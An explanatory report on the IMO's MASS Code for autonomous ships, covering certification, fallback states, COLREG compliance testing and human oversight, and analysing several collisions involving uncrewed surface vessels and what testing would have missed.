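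A ship that passes receives a MASS Safety Certificate from the administration or an organisation it recognises, such as a classification society. Each control centre ashore needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Surveyors return every year and after major modifications, which may include software updates that could affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. These surveys partly close the gap that Vasanthan and colleagues noticed in 2025, when regulations did not explicitly require new tests after an update. But a change to the distance at which a ship gives way might affect none of those three qualities, even though it could change the ship's behaviour in every encounter. The owner should also re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change, and an administration could use that review to ask for new encounter tests.

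### The operational envelope and what lies beyond it

The operational envelope describes the ship's capabilities and limits in terms of area, weather, traffic, communications coverage and division of tasks. Each system aboard also has its own limits, which the Code calls its operational design domain. A system can leave its domain while the ship stays within its envelope. The table shows how this might happen on an imaginary cargo ship that relies on cameras in clear weather and on an operator ashore in fog.

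| Event | State under the Code | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, with the link to shore working | Normal operation | Software keeps the look-out and steers |
| Fog blinds the cameras | Degraded state, still inside the envelope | The operator takes over the look-out and slows the ship |
| The link then fails | Fallback state, outside the envelope | The ship carries out a response its designers chose in advance, such as stopping |
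| The stopped ship drifts towards a shoal | Contingency plan | The ship drops its anchor and calls for help |

IMO's template for the concept of operations suggests limiting traffic to "X" ships within six nautical miles. The applicant has to choose the number, which affects how much time people have to step in. A ship at 10 knots and another approaching head-on at 20 knots close a six-mile gap in 12 minutes. If the second ship's arrival exceeds the limit and triggers a handover, the person taking over has at most 12 minutes to understand the traffic and avoid a collision, and much less time to act early.

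Under the Code, designers should define each fallback state in advance, assess its risks and make it testable. This is difficult for collision avoidance because the best response depends on whether the ship has to give way or stand on. The table shows how close the ships in the crossing would come if one of them went into a fallback state after six minutes. If the ship in fallback has to give way, the other is assumed to hold its course and speed. If the ship in fallback has to stand on, the other is assumed to turn 60 degrees to starboard at the same moment, as it should.

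| Fallback response | CPA if the ship should give way | CPA if the ship should stand on |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 2 miles | 0.73 miles |
| Holds course and speed | 0 (collision) | 1.41 miles |

If a fault occurs during an encounter, stopping is the better choice for the give-way vessel, but it halves the margin for the stand-on vessel. A ship with one fixed response to faults will therefore do the wrong thing in one of the two roles. To choose correctly, it needs a record of its role that survives the fault. Testers could check this by making the software fail halfway through an encounter, once in each role.

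Under the Code, the ship should be able to notify its own crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state. The Code has no such provision for notifying nearby ships. A vessel "not under command" shows two red lights at night, but it is unclear whether this status covers a ship with a working engine and rudder that has stopped because its software reached a limit. If it does not, an officer on a nearby ship would see an ordinary power-driven vessel slow down for no apparent reason.

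### What "in accordance with COLREG" requires

Chapter 16 of the Code, on safe navigation, calls for the ship to comply with the COLREGs. Its section on collision avoidance adds that the navigation system needs to be able to act "in accordance with COLREG" to avoid hitting other ships or running aground. This requirement comes with three "expected performances", which are more detailed statements for designers to meet.

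| Expected performance | Figure that an assessor still has to supply |
|---|---|
| Decisions to change course or speed are timely and within safe operating limits | The latest acceptable moment to act |
| Action rests on an assessment of the risk and of what would avoid it | The CPA and TCPA at which risk begins |
| Action does not lead to another situation of intolerable risk | How much risk is intolerable |

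None of the three contains a distance, a time or a pass mark. The definition of intolerable risk sets no threshold either, since it covers any risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable. The expected performances also omit much of what the rules require, such as which way to turn, when to stand on and how to make a manoeuvre noticeable.

These omissions matter because a ship can satisfy a requirement by meeting all the expected performances attached to it. An assessor could reasonably find that the early turn to port in the crossing met all three, although it breaches Rule 15. Only the chapter's general clause on complying with the COLREGs would then give grounds for refusing approval. Assessors therefore need to test the ship against the rules themselves and use the expected performances as a supplement.

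The Code's overall standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, and the applicant and the administration agree on the detailed criteria. Without good figures for how often human crews break the rules, one administration could follow the Code by accepting 300 simulated encounters without a failure, and another could follow it by demanding 30,000.

The Code's provisions on software are just as general. Decision-making should be transparent and explainable, which may be hard to achieve for a controller that learned by trial and error. A planner restricted to verified moves, like Krasowski and Althoff's, could at least report which duty it had identified and which turns it had classified as safe. The Code doesn't specify how to judge whether such an explanation is good enough.

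Under the Code, an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships, so an applicant cannot defend a failed encounter by arguing that the other ship should have kept out of the way because the applicant's ship had no crew.

### Going to sea before approval

An owner needs a certificate to operate the ship, but cannot finish the required tests without taking it to sea. Under the Code, an administration may therefore issue a provisional certificate once the applicant has tested the individual systems and the administration has accepted the results of any simulations in the plan. The provisional certificate is valid only for a stated period and area.

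Trials also need extra safeguards, such as operating the ship in a different mode from the one in its final design. For example, a ship that will later sail without a crew could carry one during trials. The administration would then need to examine each takeover by the crew before counting the encounter as a pass, as with the commercial trials.

States disagreed about who should permit these trials. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records a concern that the draft Code did not make clear whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. The adopted text gives this responsibility to the "Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state. A coastal state can still influence trials in its own waters, because the resolution that adopted the Code allows for additional safety measures within each government's jurisdiction.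 For example, a Norwegian-flagged ship on trial off Denmark might have to satisfy both governments.

The Code recommends simulations or model tests before a full-scale trial, but says simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing". This is sensible, because simulators can get a ship's motion, its sensors and other crews' behaviour wrong. But sea trials alone are too slow to show a low failure rate. Suppose a ship must be tested in five types of encounter (head-on, overtaking, being overtaken, and crossing in each role). By the 3/*n* bound, showing that it fails fewer than 1 in 100 encounters of each type takes about 300 of each without a failure, or 1,500 in total. If each encounter takes 18 minutes and repositioning the ships takes another 18, the trials would take 900 hours, or about 113 eight-hour days.

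A workable plan would estimate the failure rate in simulation and repeat a sample of the same encounters at sea to check the simulator. The Code does not specify how large the sample should be or how closely the simulated and real tracks must agree. Remote operators should take part in validating the system in "real-case scenarios", so some of these trials should also measure how quickly a person can take over.

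### A human who can always take over

A human master must be responsible for the ship at all times. The master may work from a control centre ashore, but should be aboard if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time. The Code does not limit how many ships one master may be responsible for. According to the Code, however, an administration may need to review its approval when a control centre that operates one ship takes on a second.

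In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), a scholar of the law of the sea, sees a contradiction between autonomous functions, which work without human intervention, and the Code's requirement for human oversight and control. Friedman, who worked from an advanced draft of the Code, doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice and adds that the manning provisions seem to require people on board.

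The adopted text resolves part of this question because it allows each ship's manning document to assign a role to a remote operator instead of a crew member, and a remote operator is by definition a person. Autonomy and oversight can also coexist in principle, because software can choose every turn while a person watches and can overrule it.

Under the Code, crew and remote operators should also "always be able and prepared" to take over from an autonomous function, without risk to the outcome. Nobody can take over a ship with no one aboard when its link to shore fails. The ship must then rely on its fallback response, which may have to deal with an encounter already under way. An operator supervising four ships also cannot be prepared to take over all of them at once. A strict reading of the clause would remove much of the economic reason for autonomy, while a loose reading would leave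 the human master responsible for ships that they cannot control in time.

The Code lets an administration treat a control centre as directly associated with the bridge, so that international watchkeeping standards can apply to the people in it. One delegation told the committee in May that nobody yet had enough experience of such centres to decide this. The committee kept the provision, and IMO plans to develop detailed guidance on training and watchkeeping, followed by mandatory standards.

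### The case for goals without numbers

In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot defends the Code's use of goals instead of technical solutions. Talbot helps to lead the autonomous ships group at IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers and scientists. He argues that autonomous vessels range from small survey craft to large remotely operated ships, and that the technology is changing too quickly for detailed rules. The Code does not specify how a ship should recognise that it is nearing its limits or what evidence would show that its fallback response is safe. Talbot thinks a goal-based code should leave these questions to engineers and regulators.

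Attempts to put numbers into the COLREGs support this view, because no single distance suits all ships and waters. A figure in the Code would have the same problem, and changing it would require further international negotiation.

Talbot also sees a risk that every developer, classification society and regulator will interpret the Code separately. Two flag states could set very different minimum distances. In the crossing, a ship that had to keep half a mile clear and would turn 60 degrees could wait until the other ship was one mile away, about four minutes before a collision. A ship that had to keep two miles clear would have to make the same turn at four miles. Both would hold valid certificates, and the officer of the other ship could not know which to expect.

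Some variation is tolerable, since human crews also vary. The greater danger is that an owner could choose the flag with the easiest tests. The Code partly guards against this, because a certificate lapses when the ship changes flag and the new administration has to satisfy itself that the ship complies. A strict state therefore does not have to accept a lenient state's decision, but crews at sea may still meet ships that a lenient state has approved. Some states may also lack the staff to judge an application. At the May session, delegations pointed out that many developing countries have little technical expertise in overseeing these ships.

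Talbot proposes a shared engineering interpretation that would link each requirement to the functions that meet it, the evidence for those functions, and the people responsible for providing and accepting that evidence. For collision avoidance, IMO could go further, without setting any distances itself, by asking every applicant to state the distances and angles at which the ship acts, the number of encounters of each type, the number of failures and the number of human takeovers. Administrations could still reach different decisions, but outsiders could see how they differed.

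According to Friedman, the ship's sensors raise a further legal problem. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a foreign ship loses its right of innocent passage through a coastal state's territorial waters if it collects information to the prejudice of that state's security. An autonomous ship may do this unintentionally, because the cameras and microphones that help it keep a proper look-out record everything around it. An owner who improves the ship's compliance with Rule 5 could therefore also give a coastal state a reason to object to its passage.

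### What states tried to change

Several proposals in the months before adoption concerned records, which determine what anyone can later check. In *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS (the International Association of Classification Societies) proposed deleting three expected performances from the navigation chapter. These covered:

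- records of the ship's movements and activities, to the standard of a voyage data recorder (a ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box)
- automatic storage of navigation records on board and ashore when there is no crew
- automatic records of when the ship entered a degraded state or carried out a fallback response.

The sponsors considered them duplicates of provisions elsewhere, and the adopted chapter omits them. The general provision on data is fairly strong. Logs should allow investigators to reconstruct a complete record of the ship's operations, including automated decisions, and every ship under the Code should carry a voyage data recorder. This could give testers the internal records they need to find the cause of a late turn. But the final text leaves out an explicit reference to logging fallback states, which the sponsors had suggested in case the deletion left a gap.

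They also proposed giving port and coastal states access to the logs on request, but the adopted Code gives access only to the flag administration and marine investigation authorities. A coastal state's investigators could therefore ask for the data after a collision. A port authority would have no such right if it wanted to know why a ship had crossed ahead of three ferries without hitting any of them.

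On fallback states, the earlier draft called for a response that avoided harm "as far as practicable". The final text is stricter because it drops those words. No designer can guarantee that a response will never cause harm, so an administration will probably have to apply that qualification anyway when it judges the risk assessment.

Some objections did not lead to a change. One state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability for highly autonomous ships, meaning that owners would pay for damage without proof of fault. The adopted preamble does not mention liability. The Cook Islands thought the draft gave too little weight to the human element and asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers whose jobs disappear.

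### Gathering experience before the Code becomes binding

At the May session, the committee agreed to establish an experience-building phase, in which governments and companies will report how the voluntary Code works in practice. Japan suggested a standard feedback form, South Korea proposed a three-stage programme, and the industry association One Sea called for standardised data collection with strict deadlines. Some delegations warned against making the reports too burdensome, particularly for developing countries.

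IMO's timetable runs as follows.

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Work on a framework for the experience-building phase |
| 2028 | Develop the mandatory Code and consider a new SOLAS chapter to bring it into force |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adopt the mandatory Code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory Code enters into force |

IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules the committee's next meeting for 14 to 18 December 2026, so the committee had not yet agreed a framework as of early December.

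The later dates may slip. The classification society DNV's summary, *IMO MSC 111* (2026), calls 2032 the earliest date and notes that the committee may need to revisit the timetable. It adds that the committee can adopt the mandatory Code without completing the experience-building phase. Governments could therefore bind ships to the Code before collecting all the evidence meant to improve it. Some delegations addressed this risk in May, arguing that the quality of the rules should come before the 2030 target.

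How much the phase reveals about collision avoidance will depend on the form that states agree on. If ten ships each had ten encounters a day for 300 days a year, they would have 60,000 encounters in two years. If there were no failures and all the ships used the same software, the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 20,000. If each ship used different software, the bound for each would be only 1 in 2,000. Reports that gave only voyages completed and hours sailed would not support either calculation.

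The data could also disappear before anyone analyses it. The Code requires owners to keep logs for at least 30 days. At ten encounters a day, a ship that kept only the minimum would have records of about 300 encounters, enough to show a failure rate below 1 per cent but not much lower. Regularly transferring the logs to the flag administration would prevent this loss and let the administration compare ships that use the same software.

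### Vessels outside the Code

Most uncrewed craft tested so far are too small for the Code to cover, or belong to navies. IMO invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable" to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage, but until they do, these craft depend on national guidance and private standards.

In the United States, the Coast Guard has had trouble finding out where uncrewed vessels are. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reports that several had operated in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports without first coordinating with the Captains of the Port, the officers responsible for safety there. In its notice, the Coast Guard strongly recommended that operators notify these officers as early as they can and give them the information listed in its guidance on uncrewed operations.

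A recommendation does not oblige an operator to produce test results, although the Coast Guard warned that uncoordinated operations could amount to a hazardous condition. The COLREGs bind American vessels by Act of Congress, and guidance cannot override a statute. An officer's satisfaction with an operator's report therefore does not excuse the craft from any of the rules, and an operator who follows all the advice could still be at fault the first time its craft meets another vessel.

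Classification societies are beginning to fill the gap for small vessels. *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Schuler, 2026) reported on 2 December that the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had published requirements for commercial and government USVs under 500 gross tons. Like the Code, they set goals and functional requirements, and they cover structure, machinery, autonomous and remote control, and safe fallback arrangements. Owners of vessels under 24 metres can choose between classification and certification by an independent third party. The 11-metre boat from the MAXCMAS trials would have qualified for this choice, but the 40-metre *Sea Hunter* would not.

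A class certificate under these requirements could show that a vessel is sound and stops safely when something breaks, but neither fact shows that it would turn the right way when another ship is on its starboard side. A buyer who wants evidence about the COLREGs should therefore ask which encounters the society tested. Other societies have addressed parts of the problem in more detail. DNV, for example, has look-out requirements, and its researchers have listed situations to test. But a ship could meet one society's look-out standard and another's fallback standard without anyone having tested a complete encounter.

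The United Kingdom has a more direct approach for military vessels. *Maritime Autonomous Ship Systems*, published by BMT, an engineering consultancy that contributed to the work, describes a guide to the COLREGs from the Naval Authority Group, which certifies shipping for the Ministry of Defence. The guide, which had appeared by early 2022, explains from first principles what a compliant system has to do. Experts from the Royal Navy and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency reviewed it. The Naval Authority Group then derived its certification rules for autonomous systems from the guide, and planned to test those systems in a simulated sea that the developer does not control.

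This arrangement has two advantages over the US Navy's, in which the office that buys the vessels also runs the trials. A separate authority decides what compliance means, and developers cannot tune their software to their own simulator. The authority could test every company's software on the same encounters, keep some of those encounters secret, and repeat the tests after each update. It would still need accurate data on how each vessel turns and stops, and the company that built the vessel is likely to be the main source. An independent test would therefore have to begin with measurements of the vessel at sea.

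## What have collisions involving uncrewed vessels shown?

In August 2024, two small USVs collided with American pleasure craft in separate incidents three days apart. Both collisions led to official investigations. The USVs were far too small for the MASS Code to apply, and the waters were under the American inland rules, but the relevant duties are the same in the COLREGs.

### Baltimore: a system switched off

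On 7 August a 16-foot craft called VICAR 602, built under a government contract, cut a rowing scull in half in Baltimore during a 72-hour endurance test. The test team had switched off the craft's collision-avoidance system because a safety boat was within its detection range, and the system would presumably have kept reacting to that boat.

That left the crew watching the test as the craft's only look-out. To do the job properly, they had to watch for other boats as well as breakdowns, and be able to stop the craft in time. Covering 72 hours takes eighteen four-hour watches. The team also lacked approval for the location. A reviewer could have asked whether rowers used the water and who would look out for them.

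An escort is a problem for avoidance software because it speeds up and slows down. A boat that matches the craft's course and speed doesn't require the software to turn, but one that is 100 metres astern and 1 knot faster will catch up in a little over three minutes. That is well inside the six-minute warning limit that the MAXCMAS researchers used in San Francisco Bay. The team could have fitted the safety boat with a satellite receiver and set the software to ignore only the contact at that position. The ignored area would have to be small, or the software could also ignore a scull passing close to the safety boat.

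The maker said that the system could follow Rules 13 to 17, but gave no standard to support this. Even if the claim was true, those rules cover few encounters with a rowing boat. The head-on and crossing rules apply only between two power-driven vessels, and Rule 18 does not rank rowing boats. Unless one vessel is overtaking the other, no steering rule determines whether a motor craft or a scull must keep clear. Both crews must rely on the general duties to keep a look-out, go at a safe speed and follow the ordinary practice of seamen. Software could therefore pass every test of Rules 13 to 17 without being tested against a vessel like the one that VICAR 602 hit.

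Switching the system on would also have helped only if it could detect the scull, which is low, narrow and unlikely to carry AIS.

The rower's look-out was also in question. A sculler faces the stern and has to turn round to see ahead, but Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out. This makes a rowing boat a useful test target, because its rower may never notice the vessel under test and may therefore hold course throughout the encounter.

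The Coast Guard's 2026 guidance on look-outs and early contact with the Captain of the Port would have prompted the right questions in Baltimore but would not have required the team to leave the avoidance system on.

### Lake Erie: a craft that could not avoid anything

On 10 August a 45-foot motor yacht struck a research craft about six miles from Monroe, Michigan. The craft, a 15.7-foot SeaTrac SP-48, belonged to the US ocean and weather agency, NOAA, which was using it to collect water samples. It jammed in one of the yacht's propeller pods, and the two vessels were towed to a marina still stuck together. One person had a minor injury. The research craft, worth about $186,000, was beyond repair, and the yacht had about $100,000 in damage.

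Within days of the collision, the Coast Guard was asking about the craft's lights and collision-avoidance system, according to an incident notice from NOAA (2024). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in October 2026 as report MIR-26-32. According to Schuler (2026) in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, the craft was in a mode called "adapted hold", in which it returned to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. It was automated rather than autonomous, because it had no means of assessing traffic or deciding to move out of the way. A remote pilot ashore monitored it only passively, which the NTSB judged insufficient for the conditions.

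A vessel holding position must still follow the steering rules. Under Rule 3, a vessel is under way unless it is at anchor, aground or tied to the shore, so the craft had the duties of any power-driven vessel. Whether it had to give way or stand on depended on which way its bow pointed, so its role could change each time it turned back towards a waypoint. It could perform only the first part of the stand-on duty, which is to do nothing unexpected.

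The craft was also hard to see, with only about a foot of its hull above the water. Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns* cites an early account from the local sheriff's office, which describes two-foot waves and a speed of about 25 miles per hour (11 metres per second), presumably the yacht's. At that speed, the yacht's operator would have had to spot the craft from 335 metres away to have 30 seconds to work out what it was and turn. At that distance, a foot of hull looks about a tenth as high as the full moon. A person with normal eyesight could see that on flat water, but two-foot waves could repeatedly hide it.

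The yacht's operator never saw the uncrewed research craft. Swanson (2026) reports in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* that the yacht had no AIS, its radar mast was folded down, and its operator was not monitoring the radio or chart display. But better equipment might not have helped much, because the NTSB concluded that the radar and AIS typically found on pleasure boats in the area were unlikely to detect the research craft.

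Even limited avoidance equipment on the craft might have prevented the collision. If the craft had detected the yacht 30 seconds away and could travel at 3 knots, it could have moved about 46 metres. That is enough to miss a yacht a few metres wide, though it is hardly "well clear". The craft also had no way to sound a warning, although Rule 33 requires even a vessel this small to carry a means of making an efficient sound signal. A horn loud enough to hear over the engines could have prompted the yacht's operator to look up.

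### The six recommendations

The NTSB found that no industry-wide standards specifically covered how easily others can perceive a USV, how it avoids collisions or how safely it navigates in American inland and territorial waters. It made six recommendations.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Coast Guard | Establish national safety standards for USVs, including visibility and collision avoidance |
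| Coast Guard | Put those standards into federal regulations |
| NOAA | Require its USVs to be sufficiently visible to other boaters where they operate |
| NOAA | Test whether other boaters can detect them |
| NOAA | Match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location |
| SeaTrac | Redesign the SP-48 to make it easier to see, as far as practicable |

The fourth recommendation calls for testing whether people on other vessels can detect the USV, which work on collision-avoidance software almost never does. That work usually tests whether the USV can detect other vessels, but in this case the other vessel failed to detect the USV. NOAA would have to run the tests with the kinds of boats its craft are likely to meet, including ones without AIS or a working radar. The operators must not be told to look for a small grey hull, because they would then find it sooner.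 Testers could instead ask each operator to report everything they see on a course containing the USV and several buoys and boats. If 59 operators in a row spotted the USV in time, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of similar operators would do so in similar conditions.

The word "actual" matters in the recommendation on monitoring because a craft that returns to its waypoints by itself can look autonomous to the person supervising it, who may then pay less attention. On Lake Erie, only the remote pilot could have decided to take avoiding action. Passive monitoring might be acceptable for a vessel that can detect traffic and give way, but the operator would first need evidence that it can.

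The NTSB's approach also differs from the stricter reading of Rule 5. Swanson had earlier reported a Coast Guard officer's argument that uncrewed vessels fail to meet the rules on keeping a proper watch. The NTSB concluded that the research craft was effectively without a proper look-out, but it blamed poor visibility and inadequate monitoring, and recommended improving both. This implies a USV could keep a proper look-out with nobody aboard. However, the NTSB does not decide legal liability, so a court could disagree.

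The NTSB also cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. The Coast Guard drafted a circular of best practices for autonomous vessels in September 2020 and had been drafting a separate internal instruction since July 2021. The Coast Guard had issued neither when the NTSB reported in October 2026, although it had issued other guidance.

### A survey craft in a wind farm

A similar collision happened in the Greater Gabbard wind farm, off eastern England, at 12:13 on 19 September 2025. The *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), records that the 22.4-metre crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* was taking people to a turbine when it collided with *X18*, a 4.58-metre USV carrying out an underwater survey. *X18* sank. The *Iceni Legend* took on water through its damaged port bow but returned to port without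 help, and none of the six people aboard was hurt.

The sky was clear, the sun was low and there was a swell of half a metre. MAIB has finished its investigation but has not yet published the causes. It examined whether the vessels could see and communicate with each other, and how regulations treat uncrewed craft.

The damage does not show which vessel should have given way. The port bow of the *Iceni Legend* hit the starboard side of *X18*. If this was an ordinary crossing between power-driven vessels, *X18* had the other vessel to starboard and had to keep clear. But if survey work restricted *X18*'s ability to manoeuvre, Rule 18 required the *Iceni Legend* to keep clear instead. Vessels can also turn just before they collide. An assessor would need to know what equipment *X18* was using, what signals it showed and how both vessels moved in the minutes before the collision.

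CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel* probably describes the same accident, though it names neither vessel. The transfer vessel's crew was steaming into the sun's reflection and did not see the low-lying USV, which sank immediately after the collision. CHIRP thinks the crew relied too much on eyesight and should have slowed down and used radar and AIS more. It also wants regulators to consider mandatory tracking of USVs.

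Both proposals could help, but they depend on each other. A crew that checks its screens may still miss a small USV that returns a weak radar echo and has no reliable AIS signal. Even if the USV broadcasts its position, somebody on the other vessel has to be watching, and nobody aboard the Lake Erie yacht was keeping watch.

### Two Navy tests off California

Two accidents in 2025 involved the small drone boats that the US Navy is buying alongside its larger vessels. On 23 June, a support boat was towing one of the drones out of Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* blamed an "inadvertent command"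 but did not answer when asked whether it came from a person or a technical fault.

The following month, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the boats' makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, which built VICAR 602 under its earlier name, Maritime Applied Physics. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) judged from the footage that BlackSea's boat had hit Saronic's.

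The July collision most closely resembles the encounters in simulators, because two uncrewed vessels were under way and one was approaching the other from starboard. In an ordinary crossing, the stalled boat would have had to give way, but it could not move. If its failure made it "not under command", the other boat had to keep clear. A tester can easily reproduce this by stopping one vessel's software mid-encounter, then check whether the other vessel's software still acts as if the stopped vessel will give way.

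What went wrong aboard the second boat is not public. Its sensors may have missed the stalled boat, its software may have predicted that the stalled boat would move, or its avoidance system may have been off. A single unnamed source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents stemmed from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both makers declined to comment. The source's explanation is plausible because separate companies supplied the boats and some of the software that controlled them. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, but the pause does not establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident.

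### What a test of the software would have missed

| Collision | Uncrewed craft's avoidance system | Human watch over the craft | Other vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, 2024 | Switched off | Crew watching the test | Scull, with the rower facing astern |
| Lake Erie, 2024 | None | Remote pilot, monitoring passively | Yacht whose operator never saw the craft |
| Greater Gabbard, 2025 | Not yet published | Not yet published | Crew transfer vessel |
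| California, July 2025 | Not public for either boat | Officials dealing with a software fault | Another drone boat |

No collision-avoidance system was running on the uncrewed vessel in either of the two American collisions with pleasure craft. A test team had switched off VICAR 602's system, and the other vessel did not have one. Neither collision was therefore caused by a working algorithm misapplying a rule. Simulated encounters, however many, would not have shown VICAR 602's developer that a test team would switch the software off.

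Neither collision tested an avoidance algorithm, so they are no evidence that such algorithms interpret the rules well. They do show that good decisions are only one of several things that must go right. The system has to be on, detect the other vessel, choose a suitable manoeuvre and carry it out. As an invented example, suppose that a craft's system is on in 90 per cent of encounters, detects 80 per cent of small boats and then chooses correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the craft always carries out the chosen manoeuvre, it responds properly in 71 per cent of encounters with small boats. Cutting wrong decisions by 90 per cent raises that to only 72 per cent, whereas keeping the system on all the time raises it to 79 per cent.

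Testers should therefore examine the craft as people will use it, with its escort and remote pilot and in all its operating modes. For each mode, including station-keeping, towing and fault-finding, the test plan should specify who or what keeps the look-out and how quickly they can stop or move the craft. Testers could then have a boat under their control approach the craft in each mode. On Lake Erie, one such approach would have shown that the craft did not react.

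Some protection should also be mechanical or electronic. A switch that cuts off propulsion while a craft is under tow might have prevented the June accident, wherever the command came from. A craft could also be designed not to run with its avoidance system off until a named person confirms that they have taken over the look-out. An inattentive person could still give that confirmation, but there would be a record of who was responsible.

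Operating a vessel beyond its limits can also cause an accident, even if its software is good. CHIRP describes an uncrewed survey vessel that capsized after its operators extended a mission despite known weather risks. The operations team understood the vessel's limits, but the commercial team did not. This was not a collision, so it offers little evidence about the COLREGs, but the same pressure to extend a mission could lead a team to keep a vessel working in fog or traffic that its sensors cannot handle.

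### Why there is no accident rate

An accident rate needs a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, such as hours under way or encounters with other vessels. Neither is available for uncrewed vessels as a whole.

A reader could count two collisions in the events of 2025 described above, three by including the capsized support boat, or four by mistaking the CHIRP account for a separate accident. So few collisions also give only a rough estimate of the long-run rate. If a fleet has two collisions in a year, and collisions occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.24 to 7.2 a year.

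Exposure figures are also missing, so the collision rate is uncertain. BlackSea had delivered more than 100 boats of the model that The Maritime Executive identified in the July collision. One collision a year among 100 boats would mean one per 5,000 hours if each boat ran for 50 hours a year, but one per 100,000 hours if each ran for 1,000. Like the Navy's mileage figures, the hours would also need to be broken down by how much traffic the boats met.

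Some accidents probably never become public. The July collision emerged about a month later through videos that Reuters obtained. Near misses usually leave no wreck or insurance claim, and an uncrewed vessel that wrongly crosses ahead of a cargo ship may cause nothing worse than a late turn. A faulty algorithm would be likely to make this kind of error, which accident investigations are least likely to find.
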